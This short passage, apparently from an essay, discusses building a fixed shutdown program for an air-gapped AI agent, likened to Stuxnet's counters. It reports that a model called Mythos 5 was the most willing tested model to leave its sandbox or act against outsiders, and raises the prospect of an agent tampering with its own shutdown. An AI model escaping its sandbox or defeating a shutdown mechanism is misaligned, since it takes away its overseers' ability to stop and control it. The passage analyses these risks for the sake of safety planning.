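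For an AI agent behind an air gap, the equivalent would be a small, ordinary program that shuts the model down after a fixed time or number of actions. People could read that program before launch and know what it would do, as they can with Stuxnet's counters. The agent would have to be unable to alter it, but both would probably be running on the same captured computer. Anthropic's later tests included tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders, so an attacker could not assume that a similar agent would not tamper with the shutdown program.
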